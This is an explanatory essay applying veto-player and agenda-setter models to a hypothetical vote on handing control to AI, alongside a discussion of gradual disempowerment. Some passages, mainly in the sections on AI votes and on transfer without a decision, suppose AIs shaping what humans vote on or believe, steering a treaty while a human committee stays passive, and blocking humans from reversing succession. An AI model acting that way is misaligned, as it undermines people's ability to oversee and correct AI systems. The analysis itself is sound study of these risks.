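Suppose three members of a chamber decide by majority on the defence and pensions budgets. The first wants 60 for defence and 20 for pensions, the second wants 20 and 50, and the third wants 20 and 20. The reversion point is 30 for each budget. The first two members prefer 36 for defence and 38 for pensions to the reversion point, because it is closer to what each of them wants, and they outvote the third. If each member had a veto, the reversion point would stand, because any change would move the budgets further from what at least one member wants.

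Unless the three ideal points lie on a straight line, a majority can always find something it prefers to the reversion point, wherever that is, so the core is empty. But a majority can move policy only a limited distance in one step. Tsebelis uses the "yolk" to set this limit. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line, which is a line with a majority of members on it or to one side, and a majority on it or to the other side. If the yolk has radius r and the reversion point is at distance d from its centre, any replacement lies within d + 2r of the centre. In the example, the reversion point is at the centre and r is 10, so any replacement lies within 20 of it.

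If the members' ideal points formed a triangle of the same shape but half the size, the limit would be 10. So under simple majority rule, a more cohesive collective veto player is more resistant to change. If all its members agree, r is zero and the group acts like one person.

Tsebelis uses veto players to explain American health care reform in the 1990s. If the House and the Senate each acted like one person, they and the president could not agree to replace any policy inside the triangle formed by their three preferred policies. Because each chamber can form different majorities, small changes may still be possible. President Clinton's ambitious plan failed, but Congress later passed smaller reforms.

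### Supermajority pivots and the gridlock interval

A supermajority rule creates something like veto players inside a group. The five residents' ideal school budgets are 16, 17, 18, 20 and 24 million dollars. Under simple majority, only a budget of 18 million cannot be changed. If a change needs four votes, an increase needs the vote of the resident at 17 and a cut needs the vote of the resident at 20, so any budget from 17 to 20 million is stuck. Under unanimity, any budget from 16 to 24 million is stuck.

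A divided group makes change harder if it needs a supermajority, but easier if it decides several issues by simple majority. If the residents wanted 10, 14, 18, 26 and 40, and any change needed four of their five votes, no status quo from 14 to 26 could be replaced.

Keith Krehbiel, a political scientist who studies the US Congress, calls a stuck range of this kind the gridlock interval. The Senate needs 60 of its 100 votes to end a filibuster, the practice of blocking a vote by prolonging debate. If we leave out the House and assume the senators' ideal points are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, an increase needs the vote of the senator at 41 and a cut needs the vote of the senator at 60, so any policy from 41 to 60 is stuck.

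Adding a president widens the gridlock interval. Suppose the president's ideal point is 10. He would veto most increases, and an override takes 67 votes, so the senator at 34 has to agree. The interval now runs from 34 to 60. If the reversion point is 38, 62 senators want an increase but can't get one. If the Senate could not override him, the interval would run from 10 to 60.

David Mayhew found that Congress passes about as many significant laws when one party controls the House, the Senate and the presidency as when control is divided. This looks like evidence against Tsebelis, because the three veto players should have more similar preferences under one party. Tsebelis replies that the filibuster means a party needs 60 senators to pass a significant bill alone, and that between 1979 and the time he was writing the minority party always had at least 40 seats. Even a united government therefore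 needed votes from the other side. This is plausible, but it explains a result that was already known, so Mayhew's finding does little to support the theory.

A majority rule can in practice require a supermajority. If a proposal needs the votes of half of all members, present or not, and a share a of them is absent, it needs 0.5/(1 − a) of the votes cast. That is two-thirds with a quarter absent, three-quarters with a third absent, and every vote with half absent. The European Parliament needs an absolute majority to amend some laws, and its leaders moved votes to Wednesdays partly to reduce absenteeism. A party that always votes no has a similar effect. If a law needs the support of four of six equal parties and one opposes everything, it needs four of the other five.

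Loosening a voting rule can allow many changes that vetoes had blocked. Until 1987, the European Community's Council of Ministers decided by unanimity in practice, so every government was a veto player. The Single European Act then introduced qualified majority voting. Hundreds of laws followed, and the member countries completed the single market within five years. The new rule probably wasn't the only cause, because the governments had signed the Act to create a single market.

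### When a veto player sets the agenda

A veto player who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer to the others is also the setter. In the earlier coalition with parties at 20, 50 and 70, if the reversion point is 0, the party at 20 would propose 20, and the party at 70 would propose 40, the highest value the party at 20 will accept. The choice of setter moves the outcome by 20 points. If the reversion point is 18, the winset runs only from 18 to 22, so the two parties would propose 20 and 22. If the reversion point is in the core, no proposal to change it can win every party's agreement. Tsebelis therefore argues that control of the agenda matters less as policy stability rises.

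Tsebelis uses agenda control to distinguish presidential from parliamentary systems. In a presidential system, the legislature writes the bill and the president can accept or veto it. In a parliamentary system, the government writes the bill and has many ways to protect it from amendment. He reports that governments introduce more than 90 percent of bills in over half of all countries. So, despite the names, parliament has more power over legislation in a presidential system, and the government has more in a parliamentary one. Some scholars dispute this for presidents with strong powers to propose laws.

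A veto player who can call a referendum and word the question may be able to bypass the other veto players. Suppose spending is 30, the coalition can't change it, and the party at 70 can put a proposal to the public. If the median voter wants 45, the public will accept anything up to 60, so that party can get 60, even though the party at 20 would have vetoed any increase. But it has to guess the voters' views correctly. Tsebelis notes that Charles de Gaulle guessed wrong in 1969 and lost the referendum.

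Courts can also move policy within the core. If a court reinterprets a law so that spending rises from 30 to 60, the party at 20 wants to reverse the ruling but the party at 70 refuses, so the new policy is as hard to change as the old one was. Tsebelis cites the US Supreme Court's rulings on school desegregation and reproductive rights as big changes that elected politicians found hard to make or undo. When veto players are far apart, they keep whatever policy is in place, including policies they never agreed to.

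### Labour laws in fifteen countries

*Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (Tsebelis 1999) is the best-known test of the theory. It covers laws and government decrees on working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries from 1981 to 1991, using data from an International Labour Organization database and an international encyclopaedia of labour law.

Tsebelis predicted that a government would produce fewer significant laws if its parties were further apart ideologically. He also expected more such laws from governments that lasted longer, and from governments that disagreed more with their predecessors and so would find more to change. He reports that the evidence supported all three predictions.

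The effect of ideological distance on law production isn't large. According to *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* (Ganghof 2003), the most ideologically diverse government produced on average about one labour law fewer than a single-party government. The result also relies heavily on four governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom, three of which lasted a very long time and so had more time to pass laws. Without these four, the relationship is no longer statistically significant.

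The finding depends on four governments, so it gives only modest support to a general theory. It would still be unfair to dismiss it for that reason alone. Greece and the United Kingdom are Tsebelis's own examples of countries with a single veto player, where the theory most clearly allows big changes, and dropping the most extreme cases weakens the result of almost any small study.

Tsebelis also reports that the total number of laws, including minor ones, rises with the number of veto players. Countries with few veto players pass several significant laws and few minor ones, and countries with many do the reverse. Small winsets should produce this pattern, because players who can agree only on small changes will pass minor laws. If coalitions were just slower to pass laws, they would produce fewer laws of every kind.

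### Budgets, inflation and taxes

Few researchers have since counted significant laws across many countries and policy areas, because it is hard to separate them from minor ones. Most have looked at spending, taxes and budgets instead.

Many economists expect governments with more parties to run larger deficits, since each party demands its own share of the budget. Tsebelis expects them to keep whatever deficit they already have. In a study of rich democracies that Tsebelis describes, Robert Franzese found that countries with many veto players kept their existing deficits, high in Italy and low in Switzerland, whereas single-party governments could move away from what they inherited. Daniel Treisman found something similar in 87 countries in the 1970s and 1980s, where federal systems seemed to preserve low inflation in developed countries and high inflation in developing ones. These countries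 differ in many other ways too, but a theory in which vetoes simply cause deficits or inflation can't easily explain why some countries with many vetoes kept them low.

The evidence on taxes is more disputed. After the United States cut its top tax rates in 1986, other rich countries followed. Mark Hallerberg and Scott Basinger found that countries with more than one veto player cut their rates by less. Tsebelis accepts this result and points out that Labour governments in Australia and New Zealand made cuts as large as Margaret Thatcher's in Britain.

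Ganghof asks why left-wing parties would cut taxes on the rich at all. He answers that finance ministers everywhere changed their minds about what high tax rates would do to their economies. If a shock can change minds in different countries' governments, it can also change them in the parties of one coalition, which then have much less to disagree about. His research on tax reform suggests that this happened. He also notes that Australia did have a second veto player, because its Senate can reject tax bills, but the cuts went through anyway.

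This is consistent with the mathematics, since the core moves when ideal points move, but it limits what we can predict from the number of veto players after a shock. A coalition with parties at 20, 50 and 70 is stuck at 45 only as long as the parties keep those views. If a crisis moves all three above 60, spending can rise to at least 60 with every party's consent.

Pérez-Liñán and Rodríguez-Raga extend the theory to presidential systems and conclude that the effect of institutions generally depends on the political actors' positions, as the absorption rule also implies.

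### Who counts as a veto player

Researchers have built many indices of veto players, which count anywhere from two to ten types. The indices rank countries differently, so at least one will probably correlate with whatever a researcher wants to explain. Ganghof makes a similar complaint about case studies. In a book on pension reform, Giuliano Bonoli found that the British government made significant concessions, although it should have been able to do what it liked. He then kept the veto player explanation by dividing the executive into several veto players, but an explanation that can be adjusted this freely can hardly fail.

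Tsebelis's counting rules are useful because they tell a researcher who counts as a veto player before the outcome is known. But some of the rules are debatable. For example, he doesn't count the British House of Lords, which can only delay bills, yet he and Jeannette Money found that the Lords have killed bills by delaying them until an election.

He also expects parties to absorb the judges they appoint, since they choose ones who share their views. Ganghof gives a counterexample from Germany, where parties and constitutional judges agree in principle that the state should tax different kinds of income equally. But the parties also want to win elections and balance the budget, so they usually favour some kinds of income over others. The judges don't face those pressures in the same way, and the Constitutional Court became an important veto player on tax.

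### Where the reversion point lies

The theory is about replacing a reversion point, so it seems to require knowing where that point is. This is easy when a rule fixes what happens if a budget fails, but much harder for most other laws. Tsebelis gives the example of a law on health and safety at work, which might affect mental health care, accident compensation and pay during pregnancy. Earlier governments may have dealt with each of these in a separate law, so researchers can't say which old policy the new law replaces until they have read it.

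His solution is to average over all possible positions. Suppose the reversion point is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Veto players at 20, 50 and 70 then block any change half the time. With a fourth at 90, they block it 70 percent of the time. This lets researchers predict how often policy changes across many cases, but it doesn't help much with a single decision. For that, they have to know what happens if the proposal fails.

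### What the veto players want

In the 1999 test, the parties' positions came mainly from experts who had placed them on a general left–right scale. Ganghof doubts that such scores measure what a party wants from a particular law on working hours. He argues that if the test had failed, researchers would have blamed the scores and kept the theory, so the test could neither support nor refute it.

This seems too strong. Random errors in the scores would usually make a real relationship look weaker, so finding one despite them is some evidence. But the errors may not be random. Experts judge parties partly by what they did in government, and if they rated parties as further apart because those parties passed little together, the test would be partly circular.

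Tsebelis's theory also assumes that veto players accept any improvement worth the trouble of passing, but real parties care about elections too. Suppose the reversion point is 70, the government wants 55, and an opposition party with a veto wants 20. In the standard model, the government offers 55 and the opposition accepts, because it prefers 55 to 70. But voters tend to reward the government when it gets things done. If the opposition expects to lose votes by helping, it may insist on a policy closer to 20.

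Ganghof measures how much a party will concede with a "sacrifice ratio", which is the greatest distance from its ideal point at which it will accept a new policy, divided by the distance from its ideal point to the reversion point. In the standard model the ratio is 1. If the opposition's ideal point is 20, the reversion point is 50 points away and the opposition's ratio is 0.6, it will accept a policy at most 30 points from its ideal, so the government has to offer 50. Small coalition parties may have a ratio above 1, since they want to stay in government and may accept a policy slightly worse than the reversion point. The true core can therefore be larger or smaller than the ideal points imply.

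Deals across issues, which the standard model rules out, are probably a bigger problem. If spending on railways is stuck at 45, the party at 70 might offer the party at 20 a tax cut in return for accepting 60, and both could gain. Tsebelis doesn't deny that such trades happen, but he leaves them out because including them would allow almost any outcome and make systematic analysis impossible. That is a reasonable choice for a general theory, but an outcome in the core may still change if the veto players have something else to trade.

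## A vote on AI succession with a human-led world as the reversion point

Nobody has voted on AI succession, so an example that combines the two models has to use invented numbers. Suppose five blocs of equal size must choose a point on a scale from 0, where humans decide everything that shapes the future, to 100, where AIs do. The blocs' ideal points are 0, 15, 30, 60 and 90, and each bloc's loss equals the distance between the outcome and its ideal point. One setter makes a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal. If it fails, the reversion point takes effect permanently.

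The blocs at the two ends resemble positions that people hold. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that wise AIs should eventually make nearly every important decision, once they have done well at smaller tasks, such as running a company, and there is strong evidence that they aren't scheming. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario about delaying very powerful AI, one commenter would rather ban the creation and deployment of new models. The bloc sizes and the positions in between are made up.

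| Reversion point | Setter's ideal point | Simple majority | Four of five | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 |

When the reversion point is a human-led world and the setter is at 90, a proposal needs the votes of three blocs to pass under simple majority. The blocs at 60 and 90 want a large transfer, so the pivot is the bloc at 30, which accepts anything up to 60. If four blocs must agree, the pivot is the bloc at 15 and the limit falls to 30. Under unanimity the pivot is the bloc at 0, which already has what it wants and votes against any transfer. A setter at 60 would get the same three results.

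If the setter's ideal point is 0, it makes no proposal and the world stays human-led. No vote takes place, so no bloc is pivotal, although four of the five blocs would have voted for a move to 15.

Now suppose that AIs will decide everything unless the blocs agree otherwise. A setter at 90 gets 90 under every rule, because all five blocs prefer 90 to 100. The result for a setter at 0 depends on the rule. Under simple majority, the pivot is the bloc at 30, which accepts 0. If four blocs must agree, the pivot is the bloc at 60, which refuses anything below 20. Under unanimity, it is the bloc at 90, which refuses anything below 80.

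These figures are the most a setter could get, since real pivots often hold out for more. If the bloc at 30 had what Ganghof calls a sacrifice ratio of 0.6, it would refuse anything above 48 when the reversion point is 0.

The same voters can therefore produce an outcome at either end of the scale, and the voting rule determines whether the setter or the reversion point matters more. Under unanimity, replacing a setter at 0 with one at 90 moves the outcome by at most 10 points, while changing the reversion point from 0 to 100 moves it by at least 80. Under simple majority, the same change of setter moves the outcome by 60 or 90 points, and the same change of reversion point moves it by 30 or not at all.

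Under a unanimity rule, the bloc that least wants to leave the reversion point decides the outcome. That is the bloc at 0 if the default is a human-led world (0), and the bloc at 90 if the default is AI control (100). People who support unanimity because they fear AI succession are relying on the reversion point being 0. If it were 100, the same rule would preserve most of the AIs' control.

### Refusing to make a proposal

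A setter at 0 preserves the human-led world just as well as a bloc at 0 with a veto does. The setter doesn't need anyone's agreement, and under simple majority it can block a change that four-fifths of the voters want. But the same power could preserve AI control. If the reversion point were 100 and the only setter wanted 100, all five blocs would prefer 90 to 100 but would never get to vote for it.

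Refusal works only if nobody else can make a proposal. If any bloc may put an alternative to a majority vote, the outcome will be 30, the median ideal point. *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* (1987) points out that the US House of Representatives has explicit procedures that weaken its committees' monopoly over proposals. The article traces committee power instead to the rules about who proposes, amends and vetoes, and in what order. It finds that the last stage, the conference where the House and the Senate settle their differences over a bill, plays a surprisingly large role.

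A bloc whose consent the rules require doesn't have this problem, because it can let everyone else propose whatever they like and vote no at the end. So for people who want to keep a human-led world, a veto is safer than control of the agenda, unless they are sure they will remain the only ones who can make a proposal.

### Who could propose succession, and whose consent would count

Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, says that to predict the result of a vote we need to know the preferences of the setters and the voters, the rules of the process, what each participant knows, and whether voters look ahead or pick the option they like better at each vote. For AI succession, almost none of this is settled, not even who the setter and the voters are.

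LessWrong's entry *Handoff* asks whether the one handing off is a single person, a team, a company, a government, a coalition of governments or humanity as a whole. Its main example is an AI company that puts its own AIs in charge of choosing research priorities, developing their successors, and dealing with governments, competitors and the public.

A company that can put AIs in charge on its own is both the agenda setter and the only veto player, so the outcome is whatever the company wants. Its decision could move the world along the scale if those AIs became powerful enough, but people outside the company would have no vote. Nardo (2026), in *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, expects that AIs might hand decisions back because the humans had acted without a broader consensus.

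Suppose instead that the law requires a government's approval. If the company's ideal point is 90, the government's is 30 and the reversion point is 0, the company can get 60. If a legislature at 15 must also agree, the company can get only 30. Requiring approval from a second government at 60 would change neither result, because the other veto players absorb it, in Tsebelis's terms. So requiring many bodies to approve succession offers little extra protection if they all want roughly the same thing.

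Governments could also be the setters. *AI 2040* presents a scenario, as a recommendation rather than a prediction, in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) from 2030 to 2040. In a podcast interview introduced by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo discusses how the two countries could reach an agreement to do this. While the agreement lasts, the two governments act much like a setter at 0 who refuses to make a proposal.

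The governments that prevent succession at first could later propose it. One *AI 2040* author wrote in a discussion of the scenario that by its epilogue "we should mostly be handing off to the AIs", but also thought it might be very difficult to make AIs competent enough at philosophy for this. A voter who trusts governments as gatekeepers therefore has to consider what those governments want in the long run.

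An international body is a third possibility. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first project to build AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work humans can, may well evolve into a world government. It tentatively recommends a project led by a coalition of democratic countries rather than by all countries or by one. Each member would have a fixed share of the votes, neither equal across countries nor proportional to population.

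Vote shares could matter as much as the voting rule. Suppose the blocs at 60 and 90 represent the countries with the largest AI programmes and get 30 votes each out of 100. The blocs at 15 and 30 get 15 each, and the bloc at 0 gets 10. With a reversion point of 0, a setter at 90 no longer needs the bloc at 30 for a simple majority. The bloc at 60 becomes the pivot, and the outcome rises from 60 to 90. If a proposal needs 80 votes, the pivot is still the bloc at 15 and the outcome is still 30.

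If the coalition also leaves out the bloc at 0, unanimity among its members gives 30 rather than 0, so a unanimous vote would not mean that humanity was unanimous. Forethought wants the arrangement to be explicitly interim, with a time limit and a permanent system to follow. The founders would then have to choose a reversion point in case the members can't agree on the permanent system.

There might also be no vote. Bentham's Bulldog compares one kind of handoff to the way each generation takes over from the last without anyone deciding that it should. Kokotajlo's commenter made a similar point about handing over trust. The setter model would not apply in that case, because it needs a proposal that people can reject. But Bentham's Bulldog expects even a gradual handoff to involve some distinct decisions. AIs could do much of the economy's work and take part in cultural life without any such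 decision, but somebody would eventually have to give them control over the legal system. A vote on that, or on AIs' political rights, would in practice be a vote on succession, even if the ballot did not call it that.

### If AIs have votes

Suppose AIs with an ideal point of 100 join the electorate as a sixth bloc, the same size as the others, leaving aside whether they ought to vote. A simple majority now requires four of the six votes, and a four-fifths majority requires five.

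| Rule | Pivot for a move up from 0, without and with the AI bloc | Pivot for a move down from 100, without and with the AI bloc |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 30, then 30 | 30, then 60 |
| Four-fifths | 15, then 15 | 60, then 90 |
| Unanimity | 0, then 0 | 90, then 100 |

When the reversion point is a human-led world, the AI bloc doesn't change the pivot under any of the three rules. It adds one vote in favour of every increase, but the number of votes required also rises by one. A setter at 90 still gets 60, 30 or 0, depending on the rule.

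This is partly luck, because the result depends on how ties are treated. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, a proposal passes if at least half the voters approve it, so three of the six blocs would be enough. The pivot would then be the bloc at 60, and a setter at 90 would get 90 instead of 60.

The AI bloc makes a clear difference if the reversion point is AI control. With the bloc voting, a setter at 0 gets 20 instead of 0 under simple majority, and 80 instead of 20 under the four-fifths rule. Under unanimity the bloc can veto every change, so the outcome stays at 100. AIs given a single bloc of votes in a human-led world could therefore do little to speed up succession but a lot to stop humans from reversing it.

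More AI blocs would change the first result as well. With two AI blocs, the simple-majority pivot for an increase becomes the bloc at 60, so a setter at 90 can pass 90. With six, the AIs outnumber the five human blocs and can pass anything without human support. Adding AI blocs has less effect under the four-fifths rule, where the pivot moves from 15 to 30 once AIs have half the votes, and the AIs need 20 blocs to pass a proposal without human support.

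Writers on this subject do consider numbers on that scale. Bentham's Bulldog suggests giving digital minds political and economic rights as one of the more promising routes to a handoff, because there could be so many of them that they would eventually make nearly all decisions. Bentham's Bulldog cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion times more digital minds than humans, but warns against taking the figure too literally. With that many votes, digital minds could meet any supermajority threshold short of unanimity.

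If succession needed separate majorities of the human blocs and of the AIs, the two groups would act as two collective veto players. With a reversion point of 0, the median human bloc, at 30, would accept nothing above 60, however many AIs there were. But the AIs could also block any return from 100.

The AIs may not want 100, and cautious AIs with votes could slow succession down. Nardo describes AIs that return decisions to humans because they can't make themselves trustworthy at higher levels of capability, or because they know they are misaligned (their goals differ from what humans intended) and are honest enough to act on it. If the sixth bloc's ideal point were 20, it would become the pivot for an increase under simple majority, and a setter at 90 would get 40 rather than 60.

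AIs could influence the decision without holding any votes, by shaping what humans vote on or what they believe about it. In the *AI 2027* branch where AIs negotiate a treaty and a human committee could object but doesn't bother, the AIs are effectively the agenda setter and the committee is the pivot. A commenter on *Types of Handoff to AIs* suggested the term "epistemic handoff" for a situation where a president makes every decision personally but bases it on an AI's briefings.

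### Succession on more than one dimension

A single scale probably leaves out too much. LessWrong's entry lists seven ways handoffs differ, including how much harm the AIs could do, how closely humans still check their decisions, how many kinds of decision they make, how easily humans could reverse the handoff, and who knows about it. A voter could accept AIs running hospitals and schools as long as humans could take back control, but refuse a much smaller permanent transfer.

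Extra policy dimensions can give the setter far more power. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, study a setter who makes several proposals in a row to voters who look ahead and understand what she is doing. Each proposal goes up against the current default, the winner becomes the new default, and the default after the last vote takes effect. They prove that if policies differ on three or more dimensions and there are enough rounds, the setter almost always gets exactly what she wants, whatever the initial default.

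Their example has three voters and four policies. Suppose the policies are a human-led world, full succession and two partial arrangements, A and B, which give AIs different powers.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter | Full succession | A | B | Human-led |
| Voter 1 | Human-led | Full succession | A | B |
| Voter 2 | A | B | Human-led | Full succession |
| Voter 3 | B | Human-led | Full succession | A |

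The human-led world is the default, and all three voters prefer it to full succession. Over three rounds, the setter proposes B, then A, then full succession, and each proposal passes.

Working backwards shows why. In the last round, the setter proposes the policy she likes best among those that can beat the default. Two voters prefer full succession to A, two prefer A to B, and two prefer B to the human-led world. A default of A therefore leads to full succession, and a default of B leads to A. This means that accepting A in the second round results in full succession, while keeping B results in A. Voters 1 and 3 prefer full succession to A, so they vote yes. The first-round choice is between the same two results, because rejecting B there would also lead to A in the end. Although no voter makes a mistake, they all end up with something worse than the human-led world they started with.

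On a single line with single-peaked preferences, this can't happen. With a reversion point of 0 and simple majority rule, a setter at 90 who reaches 60 can't go further, because the bloc at 30 would vote against any increase. The result also requires one setter with a monopoly on proposals and a limited number of rounds. How much it matters for succession depends on whether voters' views differ across dimensions. If everyone who dislikes permanent transfers dislikes large ones about as much, the setter would probably need many rounds of voting to make progress.

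Payments work like an extra policy dimension. Ali and colleagues show that a setter who can combine a policy with transfers of money gets her favourite policy under any voting rule that gives no single voter a veto, and needs only three rounds under simple majority. If AI companies could promise the public a share of enormous profits, a setter at 90 might get 90 instead of 60 or 30. In their equilibrium the setter never pays anyone, because being able to offer money is enough. The result doesn't cover unanimity, where the bloc at 0 has a veto.

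But even a bloc with a veto might consent in exchange for something it values. Bentham's Bulldog proposes a compromise in which humans keep the solar system and AIs decide what to do with the rest of the universe. Suppose the bloc at 0 loses one point for each point of AI control within the solar system, but only a tenth of a point for each point of AI control beyond it. The bloc then loses 10 points if AIs control everything beyond the solar system. If it values a share of the AIs' medical discoveries at 12 points, it will agree, and the AIs will end up with nearly all resources, even under unanimity.

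The deal relies on people caring little about distant space. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is generally true, but admits that most people might be horrified by some of what AIs could do there.

Side payments fail altogether if the bloc at 0 considers any transfer unacceptable, whatever it gets in return. When the reversion point is a human-led world, this refusal makes no difference to a vote without side payments, because the bloc votes no anyway. When the reversion point is AI control, the refusal can backfire. Suppose a setter at 0 needs four of the five blocs. The setter could get an outcome of 20 with the votes of the blocs at 0, 15, 30 and 60. If the bloc at 0 won't vote for any arrangement that leaves AIs some power, the setter needs the bloc at 90 instead, and the outcome is 80.

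### When the middle looks worst

Voter 1 in the example ranks both partial arrangements below full succession, and anyone who shares Kokotajlo's worry about the middle of the scale might do the same. According to *Types of Handoff to AIs*, humanity in an ideal world might never make a large handoff, or might hand over trust and decisions at the same time, after getting strong assurance that it was a good idea.

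Suppose the bloc at 30 also likes the middle least. It wants an outcome as close as possible to either end of the scale, and it prefers 0 to the other end. The other four blocs keep their ideal points, the setter is at 90, and a simple majority decides.

With a reversion point of 0, this bloc now votes against every transfer. The setter needs the bloc at 15 for a third vote, and the outcome is 30 instead of 60. So far, voters who fear intermediate outcomes have made succession less likely.

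With a reversion point of 20, by contrast, a proposal of 90 passes. The reversion point is 20 points from the nearer end of the scale and 90 is only 10 points from the other end, so the bloc that dislikes the middle votes for 90 along with the blocs at 60 and 90. If that bloc's ideal point were still 30, with its loss equal to the distance from that point, the setter would have got only 40.

This reverses Romer and Rosenthal's second proposition, that raising a reversion point below the median can't help the setter. Here, raising it from 0 to 20 triples the outcome. The result differs because the proposition assumes single-peaked preferences, which not all the voters here have. A compromise can also fail where an extreme proposal succeeds. Against a reversion point of 20, a proposal of 60 would lose, since only the blocs at 60 and 90 would support it.

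We don't know how many people would rank the middle last, and one bloc in five changed the result here only because it was the pivot. But when such a bloc is the pivot, a majority that would reject any large transfer from a fully human-led world might approve nearly complete succession once humans had already given up a modest amount of control.

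## What would happen without an agreement on AI succession

The five-bloc example assumed that a failed vote leaves the world permanently at 0, fully human-led, but most people who campaign for an agreement on AI expect something else. "We're currently on track for this really scary status quo," said Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2040*, in Axios' *First look* (2026). By "status quo," Larsen meant where AI development is heading if governments don't intervene, which is a reversion point that changes over time.

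### Legal and actual reversion points

The legal reversion point is the outcome the rules require if nobody agrees on a change. For AI succession it is close to 0, because the law almost everywhere gives the final say to people, whether voters, legislators, judges or company directors. The actual reversion point is what would happen in practice. In Lyndonville the two were the same, since the school board had no way to collect a tax that voters had refused. In US appropriations they differed, because the legal reversion point was zero but everyone expected a stopgap.

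A veto protects the legal reversion point only if nobody can act without the others' consent. Suppose the five blocs decide by unanimity and the law puts the reversion point at 0. The bloc at 0 can reject every proposal. But the bloc at 90 may run a large AI programme and be able to put AIs in charge of its own economy and armed forces without asking anyone. If that alone would bring the world to 40, the actual reversion point is 40. The bloc at 0 can still veto any proposal, but the outcome would then be 40 instead of 0.

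Competition can lead to AI succession even if nobody wants it. Suppose two rival companies must each decide whether to keep humans in charge of important decisions. If both do, each earns 3. If only one does, it earns 0 and its rival earns 4. If neither does, each earns 1. Whatever its rival chooses, a company earns more by handing decisions to AIs (4 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0). So without an agreement both hand them over and earn 1, although both would vote for an enforceable agreement that gave them 3. An unenforceable agreement would change nothing, because each company would still gain by breaking it.

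Some of the people building AI describe their position in roughly this way. Elon Musk, for example, has said that he joined the AI race because he believed it would go ahead without him. The remark is cited in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

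An actor with no legal right to refuse may also be able to stop others. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a scheme modelled on nuclear deterrence, in which rivals sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI on its own. Each rival would then have a veto in practice. But the threat targets bids for dominance, so it would do little if every country slowly handed decisions over to AIs at about the same pace.

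### How control could pass to AIs without a decision

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how such a transfer could happen without a sudden takeover or anyone proposing it. The paper observes that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and these systems need people to work, pay taxes, obey laws and pass on ideas. The second reason is easy to overlook because every known society has depended on people in these ways.

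Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US output, and for over a century about 60 percent of output has gone to pay for labour. People earn money by working and then spend it, so firms have to produce what people want. If AIs do the work, most people lose their main source of income, and with it their influence over what firms produce, unless somebody redistributes the money.

Firms would have several reasons to switch to AIs. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that doesn't. Employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions and follow safety rules for human workers, but they have few equivalent obligations for AIs. Once people expect AIs to take over an occupation, they stop training for it, which makes automation more necessary.

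States need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI profits to oil-funded "rentier states", which can give less attention to their citizens. A police force of AIs would have no officers who might refuse an order. Politicians might ask AIs which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law means.

Kulveit and colleagues expect elections and parliaments to formally survive much of this. In their milder scenario, people still vote and nominally hold sovereignty, but the important decisions no longer depend on citizens or even politicians. The legal reversion point would still be 0, although the actual one would be near Kokotajlo's child king with a Grand Vizier.

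One objection is that people would use one system to correct another, for instance by having the state regulate the economy. Kulveit and colleagues reply that each system can influence the other. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to shape both policy and culture. A remedy may also move the problem rather than solve it. If the government supports people whose jobs AIs have taken, it gains power over citizens who no longer fund it.

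Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and historical comparisons, and their most important claim is that people lose influence when others stop needing their work. Pensioners are a partial counterexample, since they do little paid work and many governments still treat them well. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in states that depend on other people's work, and that those workers expect to retire too. Nobody knows how a state would treat its citizens if it needed none of their work.

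### How far the transfer has gone

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several ways to measure the shift, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AIs mainly make, how much money AIs spend unsupervised, and the complexity of new laws. They also admit it is hard to know what to compare the results with.

The clearest signs come from software. Scher and colleagues noted in 2025 that some large technology companies were already saying that AIs wrote a substantial fraction of their code. Coding agents, which are AIs that carry out programming tasks by themselves, then took over quickly in early 2026, according to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander contributed to both *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*.

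Figures like these measure work, not the decisions that the succession scale tracks. For example, the amount of code that AIs write doesn't show how often the staff simply approve what the AIs suggest.

Wages are an unreliable warning sign. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AIs automate part of the work, then collapse before AIs can do all of it. Rising wages could therefore accompany either a slow transfer or the early stage of a fast one.

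Forecasts give some indication of what would happen without an agreement. Kokotajlo thinks humans are more likely than not to lose control under current race conditions, because progress would be too fast and the AIs' work too complex for people to understand (80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*). *AI 2040*, which he co-wrote, urges governments to accept a particular deal, and in the setter model anyone who makes a proposal benefits if voters think the alternative is terrible. That's a reason to check the forecasts carefully, though it doesn't make them wrong.

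### Reasons to expect a slower transfer

The mechanism described in *Gradual Disempowerment* requires AIs that are more competitive than people in almost every role. Until then, an AI that can do half of somebody's job mostly makes that person more productive, as earlier technology did. Even a very capable AI might not replace the person who signs off on a loan or a diagnosis, because customers and courts may want someone they can hold responsible. This demand for accountability would probably slow the transfer of decisions to AIs more than the transfer of work, but only as long as firms that kept people in charge could stay in business.

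Governments can help them to do so without an international agreement. A law that requires a human decision in hospitals or courts applies to every competitor in the country, so no firm can get ahead of the others by leaving those decisions to AI. Pressure from other countries remains. It is much weaker in courts or schools than in defence, where a state that keeps slower human decision-makers may fear losing a war.

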